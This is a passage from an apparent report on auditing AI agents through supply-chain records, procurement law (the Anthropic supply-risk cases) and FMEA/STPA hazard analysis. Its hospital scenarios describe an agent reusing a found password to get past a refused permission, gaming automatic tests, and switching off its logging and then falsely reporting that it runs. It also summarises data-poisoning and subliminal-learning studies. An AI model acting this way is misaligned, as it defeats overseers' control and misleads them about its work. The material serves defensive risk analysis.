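This works only if the hospital updates the list whenever the agent installs something, because a record compiled on the day of purchase would leave out any package the agent added later. Lotfi and Karim make a related point about tools that an agent discovers while running, whose behaviour isn't fixed when the hospital first deploys the agent.

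The practitioners in the report by Rahman and colleagues discussed a check that could shorten the delay. It compares the capabilities of two versions of a package and alerts reviewers if the new one can reach the network or open more files than the old one. This would catch many malicious updates, but perhaps not the one to postmark-mcp, because that package already needed permission to send email.

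The same five steps raise no alert when a model plays to the grader. The list of parts is complete, vendor A is a genuine company, the data are what vendor A described, the hash matches, and no database has an entry for the problem. Vendor A trained the model in good faith on data nobody had tampered with, so an investigator tracing the supply chain would find no compromised link. The model learned to satisfy the automatic tests because those tests decided its score.

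The metric makes the problem look like a strength. Passing 94% of test repairs is good evidence of working code only if the model learned to write working code, and this model learned to pass the tests instead.

The record does contain a clue, since the training entry mentions automatic tests. An engineer familiar with research on models that seek reward might ask how the repairs perform on real patient records. If Vendor A knew about the failure, it could also warn buyers in the limitations field. So the format has room to record this failure, but none of the five steps includes a test that would find it.

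### Problems that only the origin reveals

The supply-chain frame has an advantage for some flaws, because a model with them behaves well in every test its overseers are likely to run. One such flaw is a backdoor, a trained response to a particular trigger. Smith and colleagues discuss models that were deliberately trained to misbehave when given certain phrases. An attacker can try to create a backdoor by data poisoning, which means planting documents where a developer will collect them for training.

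In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents where a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but the attack was unreliable with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and where they made up only about 0.00016% of the training data.

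Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a subtler one or to affect a much larger model. But it does suggest that spot checks are a poor defence. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among 100 million, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing any of them. Origin records are more useful, because a developer who learns that a website was compromised can remove everything collected from it.

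But that requires more detail than most bills of materials hold. The hospital's record has one line for "public code repositories", which would cover any poisoned files without identifying them. SPDX has a separate profile for datasets, with fields for size, known bias, preprocessing and how the developer collected the data. The collection field is free text, so it could contain a full list of sources or a single vague sentence.

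In another 2025 paper, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that traits could pass between models through data that seemed unrelated to those traits. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

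The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to be misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers its developers wouldn't want. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The misaligned teacher's student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The transfer largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

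An auditor could study those numbers closely and find no reference to owls. The auditor needs to know which model generated them and whether the student model started from the same base model, and a bill of materials can record both. Inspecting the data is unreliable in general, because training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Diluting suspect data with good data may not be safe either. Poisoned examples that do little by themselves might have a stronger effect alongside clean examples that contrast with them. An auditor who approves each dataset separately could miss this, so the record should also show which datasets were used together in training.

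Supervising an agent's actions can't replace these records. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that identifies each agent, decides whether to permit each action and keeps a signed log. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the system would do all of this correctly even for an agent whose software someone had replaced with a compromised version the day before. Their supply-chain tool exists but isn't yet connected to the rest of the system.

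### Recording what an agent may do

Several proposals from 2026 would extend the bill of materials to cover what an agent can do as well as its components. Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM format has fields for how autonomous an agent is, which tools and credentials it can use, what it stores in memory, when a human must approve its actions, and which logs it leaves.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the AgentRiskBOM format for 13 open-source agents and wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. They then checked whether each type of record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the categories that applied to an agent. Ordinary software bills of materials covered 10.5% of the applicable categories, AI bills of materials covered 20.9%, and AgentRiskBOM covered 100%.

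The perfect score isn't surprising, because the same researchers designed the format, chose the categories and decided which fields each category needed. They also gave existing AI bills zero for autonomy, although SPDX has a crude field for it. More importantly, the 14 categories include credential misuse, missing approval and actions beyond an agent's intended scope, but not an objective learned in training or an agent that misreports its work. A committee that saw "100%" could easily assume the list was complete, much as the students did with the shortened fault tree.

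The format seems more useful for noticing changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 alterations to the agents' records, such as removing an approval step or turning off logging, and their comparison tool identified all of them. But the tool was built to read the fields they edited, so the test shows only that it can spot a change someone has declared. In their survey of the agents, coding agents scored highest for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, with an average of only 34.6 out of 100.

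With AgentRiskBOM, the hospital's record would correctly state that the maintenance agent may not change the protected code. The agent could still find an engineer's password in an old settings file and use it. The password wouldn't be listed among the agent's credentials because nobody had given it to the agent. A careful reviewer might look at the agent's file access, check what else it could find there, and remove the password in time. But the access workaround depends on how the agent tends to act when it is blocked, and the record describes only what the agent is allowed to do.

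Other proposals have the same limit. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes tracking an agent's prompts, tools, models and policies as separate versioned items, and deliberately keeps this intended configuration apart from what happens when the agent runs. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists AI agent security among the plans for the format's next release candidate. CycloneDX plans to add threat models and "verified intentions for coding agents" in version 2.0. These intentions describe how an organisation wants its agents to build software, so they wouldn't reveal an objective that a model had learned in training.

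Even an agent that never exceeds its permissions can cause harm. Lotfi and Karim describe a clinical agent that speeds up several patients' discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break the care pathway's rule on how long patients should stay under observation. No attacker is involved, and checking each action against a list of permitted actions would not reveal the problem.

Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a program that logs every prompt, tool call and result in an agent's session and signs a statement linking the log to the resulting code change. A gate then blocks any change without a valid record. Reviewers can also have the log compared with the task and the organisation's rules before the change goes live.

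For the hospital, such a log could show the agent opening the settings file and using the password. It would also help with the false monitoring report. If the agent switched off its own logging, its next change would arrive without a complete record, and the gate could refuse it whatever the agent told the engineer. This depends on keeping the logging program and the logs out of the agent's reach, since a signature reveals edits to a log but doesn't prevent its deletion. Kainan and Hershman describe the design but report no results from using it.

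An agent that plays to the grader would probably pass the gate too, because in any one session it works on the assigned repair, edits sensible files and passes the tests. The hospital might see a pattern by comparing hundreds of sessions with the repairs that later failed, but it would then be studying the agent's conduct over time, much as it would an employee's.

### The frame's verdict on the four failures

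The ordinary supply-chain check catches the tampered dependency but misses the other three failures, so the misses are probably not due to a generally weak procedure. Treating AI as a supply-chain component is a plausible reason for missing the access workaround and the false report, because the evidence is on the hospital's own machines and a check on the origin of parts gives nobody a reason to look at it. The case is weaker for playing to the grader, because even an overseer who saw AI differently would need a test that could distinguish a model that writes working code from one that merely passes tests.

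| Test failure | Bill of materials, signatures and flaw databases | With the 2026 proposals | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Access workaround | Missed: every part is genuine | A list of permissions shows that the agent broke a rule only if someone also has a log of what it did | Missing evidence |
| (b) Playing to the grader | Missed: nobody tampered with the model or its data | Still missed in any single session | Missing test |
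| (c) False monitoring report | Missed: the logging program is still on the list of parts, whether or not it is running | Protected session logs can expose the gap in monitoring and contradict the agent's answer | Missing evidence |
| (d) Tampered dependency | Caught before installation if the hash or attestation is wrong; otherwise caught after someone reports the flaw | Little change | Delay when a malicious version has a valid origin |

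## Supply-chain law: who counts as the source of the threat

Supply-chain law lets a government refuse everything a supplier makes, rather than just individual parts. Two US statutes give officials this power over information technology. In March 2026 the Department of War, as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, used both against Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic sued, and two courts had to decide what makes an AI model a supply-chain risk. Both looked for a person or company that might interfere with the model, so their reasoning largely left out harm that a model causes without anyone interfering.

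### Two definitions

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary of War keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers other federal agencies too.

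Both definitions describe an actor doing something to a product or system, with some effect. Officials need only show a risk that this may happen, but they have to identify the actor, the act, the product or system, and the effect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the older definition in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, quotes the newer one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

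| Slot | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Act | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | A national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance | An information-technology product, at any stage from design to retirement |
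| Effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the product, or the information on it |

Under § 4713, an agency must notify the supplier and let it respond, although the agency can delay the notice in an emergency. The head of the agency then determines in writing that national security requires excluding the supplier and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. After that, the agency can bar the supplier from its contracts and subcontracts, and the supplier has 60 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 also requires a written determination, along with notice to Congress. In both procedures, officials assess the threat and decide whether to exclude the supplier, but neither procedure includes a test of the product.

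### How a contract dispute became a supply-chain case

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses".

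Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up most of the restrictions but not these two. He argued partly that Claude might fail. Anthropic believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. If Claude gathered the extra information on its own initiative, that would be an agentic failure.

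On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it didn't. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Department relied on both statutes.

The Department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He wrote that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also objected to a policy preference "baked into the model". So at least one senior official had noticed that a model can have dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways. But Michael attributed them to Anthropic, and wrote that the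 Department had to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

### California: no adversary

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. By then, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Department had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining fear was that Anthropic would sabotage a future version, and Lin found no basis for it. She read § 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in negotiations. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had skipped required procedures.

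Lin's account of the facts comes close to defining goal-directed failure. She wrote that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. She did not rely on this in her reading of § 3252, which depended on whether Anthropic was an adversary.

She also noted that the Department tests each new Claude model before using it, and that it hadn't explained in its record why those tests would miss drift or hidden biases. Evaluation awareness could be one reason, since it can make a test misleading even if the model's weights never change. But this argument would also apply to other companies' models, so it wouldn't have helped the Department single out Anthropic.

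### Washington: what Anthropic does, not why

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had repeatedly stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles and values. A recent dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

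CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) how the majority applied the statute to these facts. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny its use, whatever the company's motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

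Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't rely forever on AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin's finding about access concerned models already in place, while the majority was considering their replacements, so the two don't conflict. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. The two courts did disagree on free speech. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

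Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". CCIA quotes her as saying that the law is about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Openly enforcing a contract is neither subversive nor deceptive. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking a designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition.

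On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing that month.

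### Dispositions that nobody intended

Neither ruling decides what happens when a model has a harmful disposition that its developer didn't want and its buyer didn't ask for. What follows is therefore an inference from the wording of the statutes, and a court could disagree.

Supply-chain law is difficult to apply to a model's unintended dispositions because it requires an actor behind the threat. Anthropic chose its restrictions, trained Claude to follow its principles and defended both in public, so the Department had an obvious company to name. When a disposition is unintended, the developer may not know that it exists. The model itself can't be the actor, since federal law ordinarily uses "person" to mean human beings and organisations. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which the military's 2012 instructions for applying an earlier version of the law describe as someone like a foreign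 intelligence service or a terrorist group.

Neither statute governs an ordinary hospital's purchases, but we can apply their definitions to the hospital's maintenance agent if we set aside § 3252's requirement that the target be a national security system.

| Test failure | § 3252 | § 4713, majority's reading | § 4713, Henderson's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Access workaround | No adversary | Doubtful: nobody trained the agent to take passwords, and the update worked | No subversive act by a person |
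| (b) Playing to the grader | No adversary | Arguable: vendor A's training led to repairs that fail | No: vendor A acted in good faith |
| (c) False monitoring report | No adversary | Doubtful: something disrupted the monitoring, but no person did so | No: the agent made the misleading report, not a person |
| (d) Tampered dependency | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The tampered dependency fits every version of the law, because an outsider secretly changed a product to misuse it. The false monitoring report shows how much the law's application depends on who acted. It involves the deception and system disruption that a supply-chain official would expect to find after sabotage, but no saboteur caused them.

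It is harder to say whether the supply-chain frame made officials overlook this kind of risk. Amodei had told the Department how Claude might fail, and Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Officials seem to have treated a warning about a model as evidence about its vendor, though they may have understood the warning and thought that judging a weapon's reliability was the military's job. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Department, defends a similar position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. The parties were also fighting over a contract, which gave them little reason to discuss objectives that neither wanted Claude to have.

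### Whether "any person" closes the gap

Under the majority's reading, vendor A could be the missing actor. It is a legal person, and it trained the model, which arranges how a model works. The model's repairs then fail on real patient records, which disrupts the hospital's software. If motives are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter that vendor A meant well. Vendor A will also train the next version, so it could create the same problem again.

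This argument has some force, but it conflates a good motive with a lack of intent. Anthropic had what the majority accepted were noble reasons, but it still intended Claude to refuse certain tasks, whereas vendor A never intended its model to satisfy the tests without fixing the code. The statute covers manipulation "so as to" deny or disrupt a product's function. That phrase can mean "in order to", which would exclude vendor A, or "with the result that", which would include it. The majority's definition of "manipulate" supports the narrower meaning, since it is odd to say that someone skilfully controls an objective they don't know about. The judges didn't have to choose between the two meanings in the Anthropic case, because Anthropic had intended the restrictions at issue.

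If a court chose the wider meaning, officials could act against vendor A once someone had discovered the failed repairs, which would be a gain. But if any developer's training can produce an unintended objective, every developer would be a potential supply-chain risk. An agency would struggle to show that national security required it to exclude one company when the replacement might have the same fault. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the Department's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Only the lack of trust distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors.

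The wider meaning also wouldn't help anyone find an unintended objective, even though the law would then cover one. The written determination has to explain why an exclusion is necessary, but nobody has to compare the model's test results with its work on real records.

### Restrictions based on country of origin

Another approach is to presume that a supplier is a threat because of where it is based. Suppose the US government barred its agencies and contractors from using any model from a Chinese developer, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

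A rule of this kind specifies the source of the threat in advance. Officials don't have to prove that a Chinese developer has done anything, only that the model came from one. This is reasonable for some threats. A government might pressure a developer to train in a backdoor, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by testing. Refusing the model removes that danger without anyone having to detect it, but the rule also excludes models with nothing wrong with them.

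The danger that persuaded the D.C. Circuit majority was what Anthropic might train into later versions. With downloaded weights, the danger is what they already contain, because the developer can't change a copy once a company has downloaded it. A company that never installs a newer version avoids later tampering but keeps any backdoor that was there from the start.

An origin rule also depends on records of what a product contains. If an American firm builds a product on a Chinese model, a rule based on the seller's nationality will miss it, so officials would need a bill of materials that names the underlying model. A domestic developer's training data can still be compromised, because someone abroad can plant poisoned documents on public websites and an American company may collect them without knowing.

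The rule does not cover domestic models with unintended dispositions. The agent that removed its safety monitor and then denied doing so belonged to OpenAI, an American company. If the hospital's vendor A were Chinese, an origin rule would remove its model, and the failed repairs would stop. But if an American vendor trained the replacement against the same kind of automatic tests, that model could learn to satisfy the grader too.

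## Analysing an AI system part by part

Parts lists and procurement laws deal with where a component came from, while reliability engineers study what happens when it breaks. They divide a system into its parts on paper, work out how each part could fail, and decide which failures to deal with first. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have used this method, the most disciplined form of the component frame, for decades.

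### Failure modes and fault trees

The standard procedure is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe it in five steps:

1. The analyst divides the system into parts.
2. The analyst writes down what each part is for.
3. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it could fail (its failure modes), the cause of each, and the effect on the rest of the system.
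4. The analyst scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the scores.
5. The analyst chooses countermeasures, usually starting with the highest totals.

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each score usually runs from 1 to 10, so their product can reach 1,000. A high detection score means that the existing checks will probably miss the failure.

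Sulaman and colleagues rated possible failures of a car's collision-avoidance system from 1 to 5 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplied the three scores. One possible failure was that the brakes might not switch from automatic to manual control. It scored 5 for severity because the car could crash, 4 for occurrence because the component was complex, and 4 for detection because reviews and tests had only a 20–39% chance of catching the cause. The result, 80, was the joint highest. The lowest, 15, was for an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors. That failure was just as severe, but the analyst judged it very unlikely. The researchers mention it as a case where the number can mislead.

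A fault tree shows how causes combine to produce a single bad outcome. The analyst joins the causes with AND gates, where every cause below the gate must occur, and OR gates, where any one of them is enough. The smallest combinations of causes that produce the outcome show where the system is weakest.

For the hospital's maintenance agent to work unmonitored without anyone knowing, the logging program must stop and the agent's status report must wrongly show it as running. If the first has a 2% chance of happening in any week and the second a 1% chance, multiplying them gives 0.02%, or one week in 5,000. But that assumes the two events are independent. If the agent causes a tenth of the stoppages and always covers them up, the true figure is about one week in 460.

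In fault-tree analysis, a common cause is a single event that makes several parts fail, such as the Browns Ferry fire, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Analysts usually account for it by adding the shared cause to the tree as its own branch. In an AI system, the shared cause may be the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives the wrong probability that they all fail. A hospital that has one copy of a model check another copy's work may get much less protection than it would calculate this way.

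### Scoring two of the hospital's failures

The scores below are invented, but a hospital's engineers could plausibly assign them. The false monitoring report appears twice, first as an analyst working through the parts list might record it, then as it actually happened.

| Test failure | Part | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
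| (d) Tampered dependency | Date-handling package | New version contains malicious code | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| (c) False monitoring report, from the parts list | Logging program | Stops recording | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |
| (c) False monitoring report, as it happened | Maintenance agent | Switches off logging and reports that it is running | 7 | 3 | 10 | 210 |

The tampered dependency is easy to score because hashes and signatures catch some malicious versions and miss others, and the package can't change that. In the second row, the analyst gives the logging program a 2 for detection because an engineer asks the agent about it every morning. If the agent has switched the program off and misreports this, the check is worthless, and the failure ranks well above the tampered dependency instead of well below it.

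The first version goes wrong because FMEA, as engineers usually apply it, depends on three assumptions that suit brakes better than agents. The first is that harm starts with a part failing. The other two are forms of the constancy claim: that a part fails just as often when someone is watching, and that the detection score measures the quality of the check, whichever part is being checked.

Past results may not correct the mistake. Suppose the logging program stops 20 times in a year. It crashes 19 times, and the agent reports each crash when asked. Once, the agent switches it off and says it is running. The morning question has caught 95% of stoppages, which would earn it an excellent detection score, but it missed the one the agent concealed. If the next version of the model conceals more stoppages, the same question will catch a smaller share of them. Staging some stoppages before purchase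 would help only if the agent couldn't tell them from real ones.

The hospital can restore the detection score's meaning by taking the agent out of the check. For example, the log server could alert an engineer whenever ten minutes pass without an entry. As long as the agent can't reach that server, the score describes the alarm again, and returning it to 2 might be fair.

A defender of FMEA could point out that the third row is also FMEA, and that 10 is the correct score for a failure no current check would reveal. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use FMEA in almost exactly this way in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The part they analyse is a model's safety training, and the failure mode is "Deceptive alignment occurs", which means that the model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause they give is training that rewards outputs that trick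 human reviewers. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

Pan and colleagues go further and add categories for an agent's conduct, including unauthorised actions and dishonesty, and for failures across networks of agents. So FMEA can include a category for deceptive failures. But although any list of parts will include the logging program, the analysis will cover an agent lying about that program only if someone has already thought of that possibility.

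Occurrence is also hard to score. Pan and colleagues note that reports of AI incidents rarely record how much the systems were used, so nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. If the hospital's engineers can only place the occurrence score for the agent's false report between 1 and 5, its total could be from 70 to 350. That range includes the tampered dependency's 108, so the ranking is little help in deciding which problem to fix first.

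Some newer versions leave out detection. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes ranking agents' failures by severity, probability and exposure. That makes sense for failures that monitoring has already found, but it can't reveal the ones monitoring missed.

### Drawing the control loop

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as an alternative. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) summarises her argument that older methods treat accidents as chains of failures, but modern products are so complex that design flaws can cause accidents even when nothing breaks. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so the analyst looks at who or what gives commands, what those commands affect, and what information comes back.

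*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four stages. The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of the control loop. In the third stage, the analyst goes through every command, called a control action, and asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too short or too long. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each unsafe action.

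At the hospital, engineers give the agent tasks and access, and can halt it. The agent changes code and installs packages. The engineers receive test results, logs and the agent's own reports.

| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers set the agent's access | Nobody cancels an old password | The agent can read files it doesn't need | Engineers cancel the password after the agent has used it | Temporary access outlasts the job |
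| The agent changes code | A needed repair never happens | The agent changes protected code without permission | A change goes live before the tests finish | The agent leaves an update half finished |
| The agent installs packages | A security fix never arrives | A package contains malicious code | The agent installs a version before anyone has checked it | An outdated package stays in use |
| Engineers halt the agent | The agent keeps working while unmonitored | Engineers interrupt an urgent repair | The halt comes after the agent has damaged records | Engineers restart the agent before finding the cause |

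The access workaround appears in the first two rows. To find it, the analyst only had to ask what would happen if the agent changed code it shouldn't, not predict that this particular agent would steal a password. In the last stage, the analyst would ask why the agent might make such a change, and could find the Monday deadline, the refused permission and the settings file that the agent can read.

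The false monitoring report is in the last row. The engineers let the agent keep running because they believe the monitoring works, and they believe that because the agent reported it. Their belief is part of what STPA calls a process model, a controller's picture of what it controls. An analyst checks where each controller's picture comes from. This check would show that the hospital needs a second source of information whether the agent had lied, made an honest mistake or misread a crash, so the analyst can find the failure without assuming that the agent deceives anyone.

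The table also includes the tampered dependency, but in less detail than a bill of materials would.

### Finding an objective nobody chose

Playing to the grader is harder to find. In the hospital's control loop, an analyst would probably write "the agent submits a repair that doesn't work", then notice that the automatic tests don't use real patient records. Both findings are useful, but they would be just as true of an agent that sometimes made ordinary mistakes. The hospital might respond by writing more tests, but a model that has learned to satisfy tests instead of repairing code may learn to satisfy those too.

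An analyst can get closer to seeing the risk by drawing a second loop around the model's training. Vendor A's grader gives a reward after each practice repair, and that reward is a control action. An analyst who asks when the reward would be wrong will quickly see that the grader might reward a repair that passes the tests but doesn't work. This step doesn't require assuming that the model has learned a goal. But STPA doesn't provide the knowledge of machine learning needed to see that thousands of such rewards could leave the model with an objective it carries into other tasks.

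*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to cover AI development as well as operation, so drawing the wider diagram is realistic. Vendor A could draw it, but the hospital probably doesn't know enough about the training.

Mylius's own example shows how much the findings depend on where the analysis starts. It began with the suspicion that an untrusted AI agent doing research inside an AI company might work against the company. Mylius took the hazards from an existing threat model, which listed 18, and followed one, the agent sending confidential data outside. The analysis left out everything before deployment. It uncovered human and organisational causes that an engineer might overlook, such as commercial pressure delaying a shutdown, or the agent persuading an auditor to approve its work.

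### How much the two methods differ

If Leveson is right, an analyst using FMEA should miss many hazards that STPA reveals. Sulaman and colleagues tested this on their collision-avoidance system. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, with long industry experience, then applied FMEA to the same documents without looking at the STPA results. The two analyses took roughly the same time.

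STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. The paper's summary diagram shows 13 hazards found by both methods, 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. In the hazard-by-hazard list, however, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards match only 11 from STPA, and the other 11 STPA hazards have no FMEA match. By this count, there were 30 distinct hazards, of which FMEA missed 11 and STPA missed 8.

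The researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results, and the types of hazard they found were much alike. FMEA found about as many software errors as STPA, although it was expected to be weak at finding them. STPA described causes in more detail, especially delayed or lost signals. Each method also found hazards that the other missed. Several of those found only with STPA involved the car braking unnecessarily, with nothing in the way. Only the FMEA included an attacker impersonating a measuring device. If the same pattern held at the hospital, STPA would be better at finding the access workaround, and FMEA might be better at finding the tampered dependency.

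With one system and one analyst for each method, though, the differences could come from the analysts. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. Sulaman and colleagues list other studies that favoured STPA, but point out that people who helped develop the method carried out many of them.

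These results weigh against a strong claim that part-by-part analysis can't find what STPA finds. A competent analyst working from a list of parts found most of what STPA did, and some things STPA missed. But none of the systems in the two comparisons could mislead the people checking it, so the comparisons don't show how well FMEA handles false reports from a system.

Research on machine learning hasn't filled that gap. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of text-to-image systems to find social and ethical risks. It didn't test which method catches an agent exceeding its permissions. Mylius compared STPA with a published outline of a safety argument for the same scenario and found causes that the outline lacked, which is encouraging, although the outline was never meant to be complete.

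Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, since STPA breaks it into small, well-defined steps. That would add another system to the process. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found that someone could steer the tool's conclusions by tampering with the description of the system being analysed, and that the tool might email a report with unresolved errors. If the hospital's maintenance agent can edit the documents that such a tool reads, the agent can affect its own safety assessment.

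### When every part works

Some harms arise only when working components are combined. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, naming the appointment. All three tools work as intended, and no attacker is involved.

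Doshi and colleagues used STPA to turn this into a rule that event details must be kept from anyone not invited. Software outside the agent would enforce the rule by blocking any email that breaks it. In a simplified mathematical model of the system, a search quickly found leaks when there were no such rules, but found none in the sequences of steps it covered once the rules were added. The hospital could use the same approach against the access workaround by labelling every password the agent reads and blocking any login that uses one.

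Teams of agents create more combinations. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager split the work among eight coders. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

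With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers allowed for those three behaviours.

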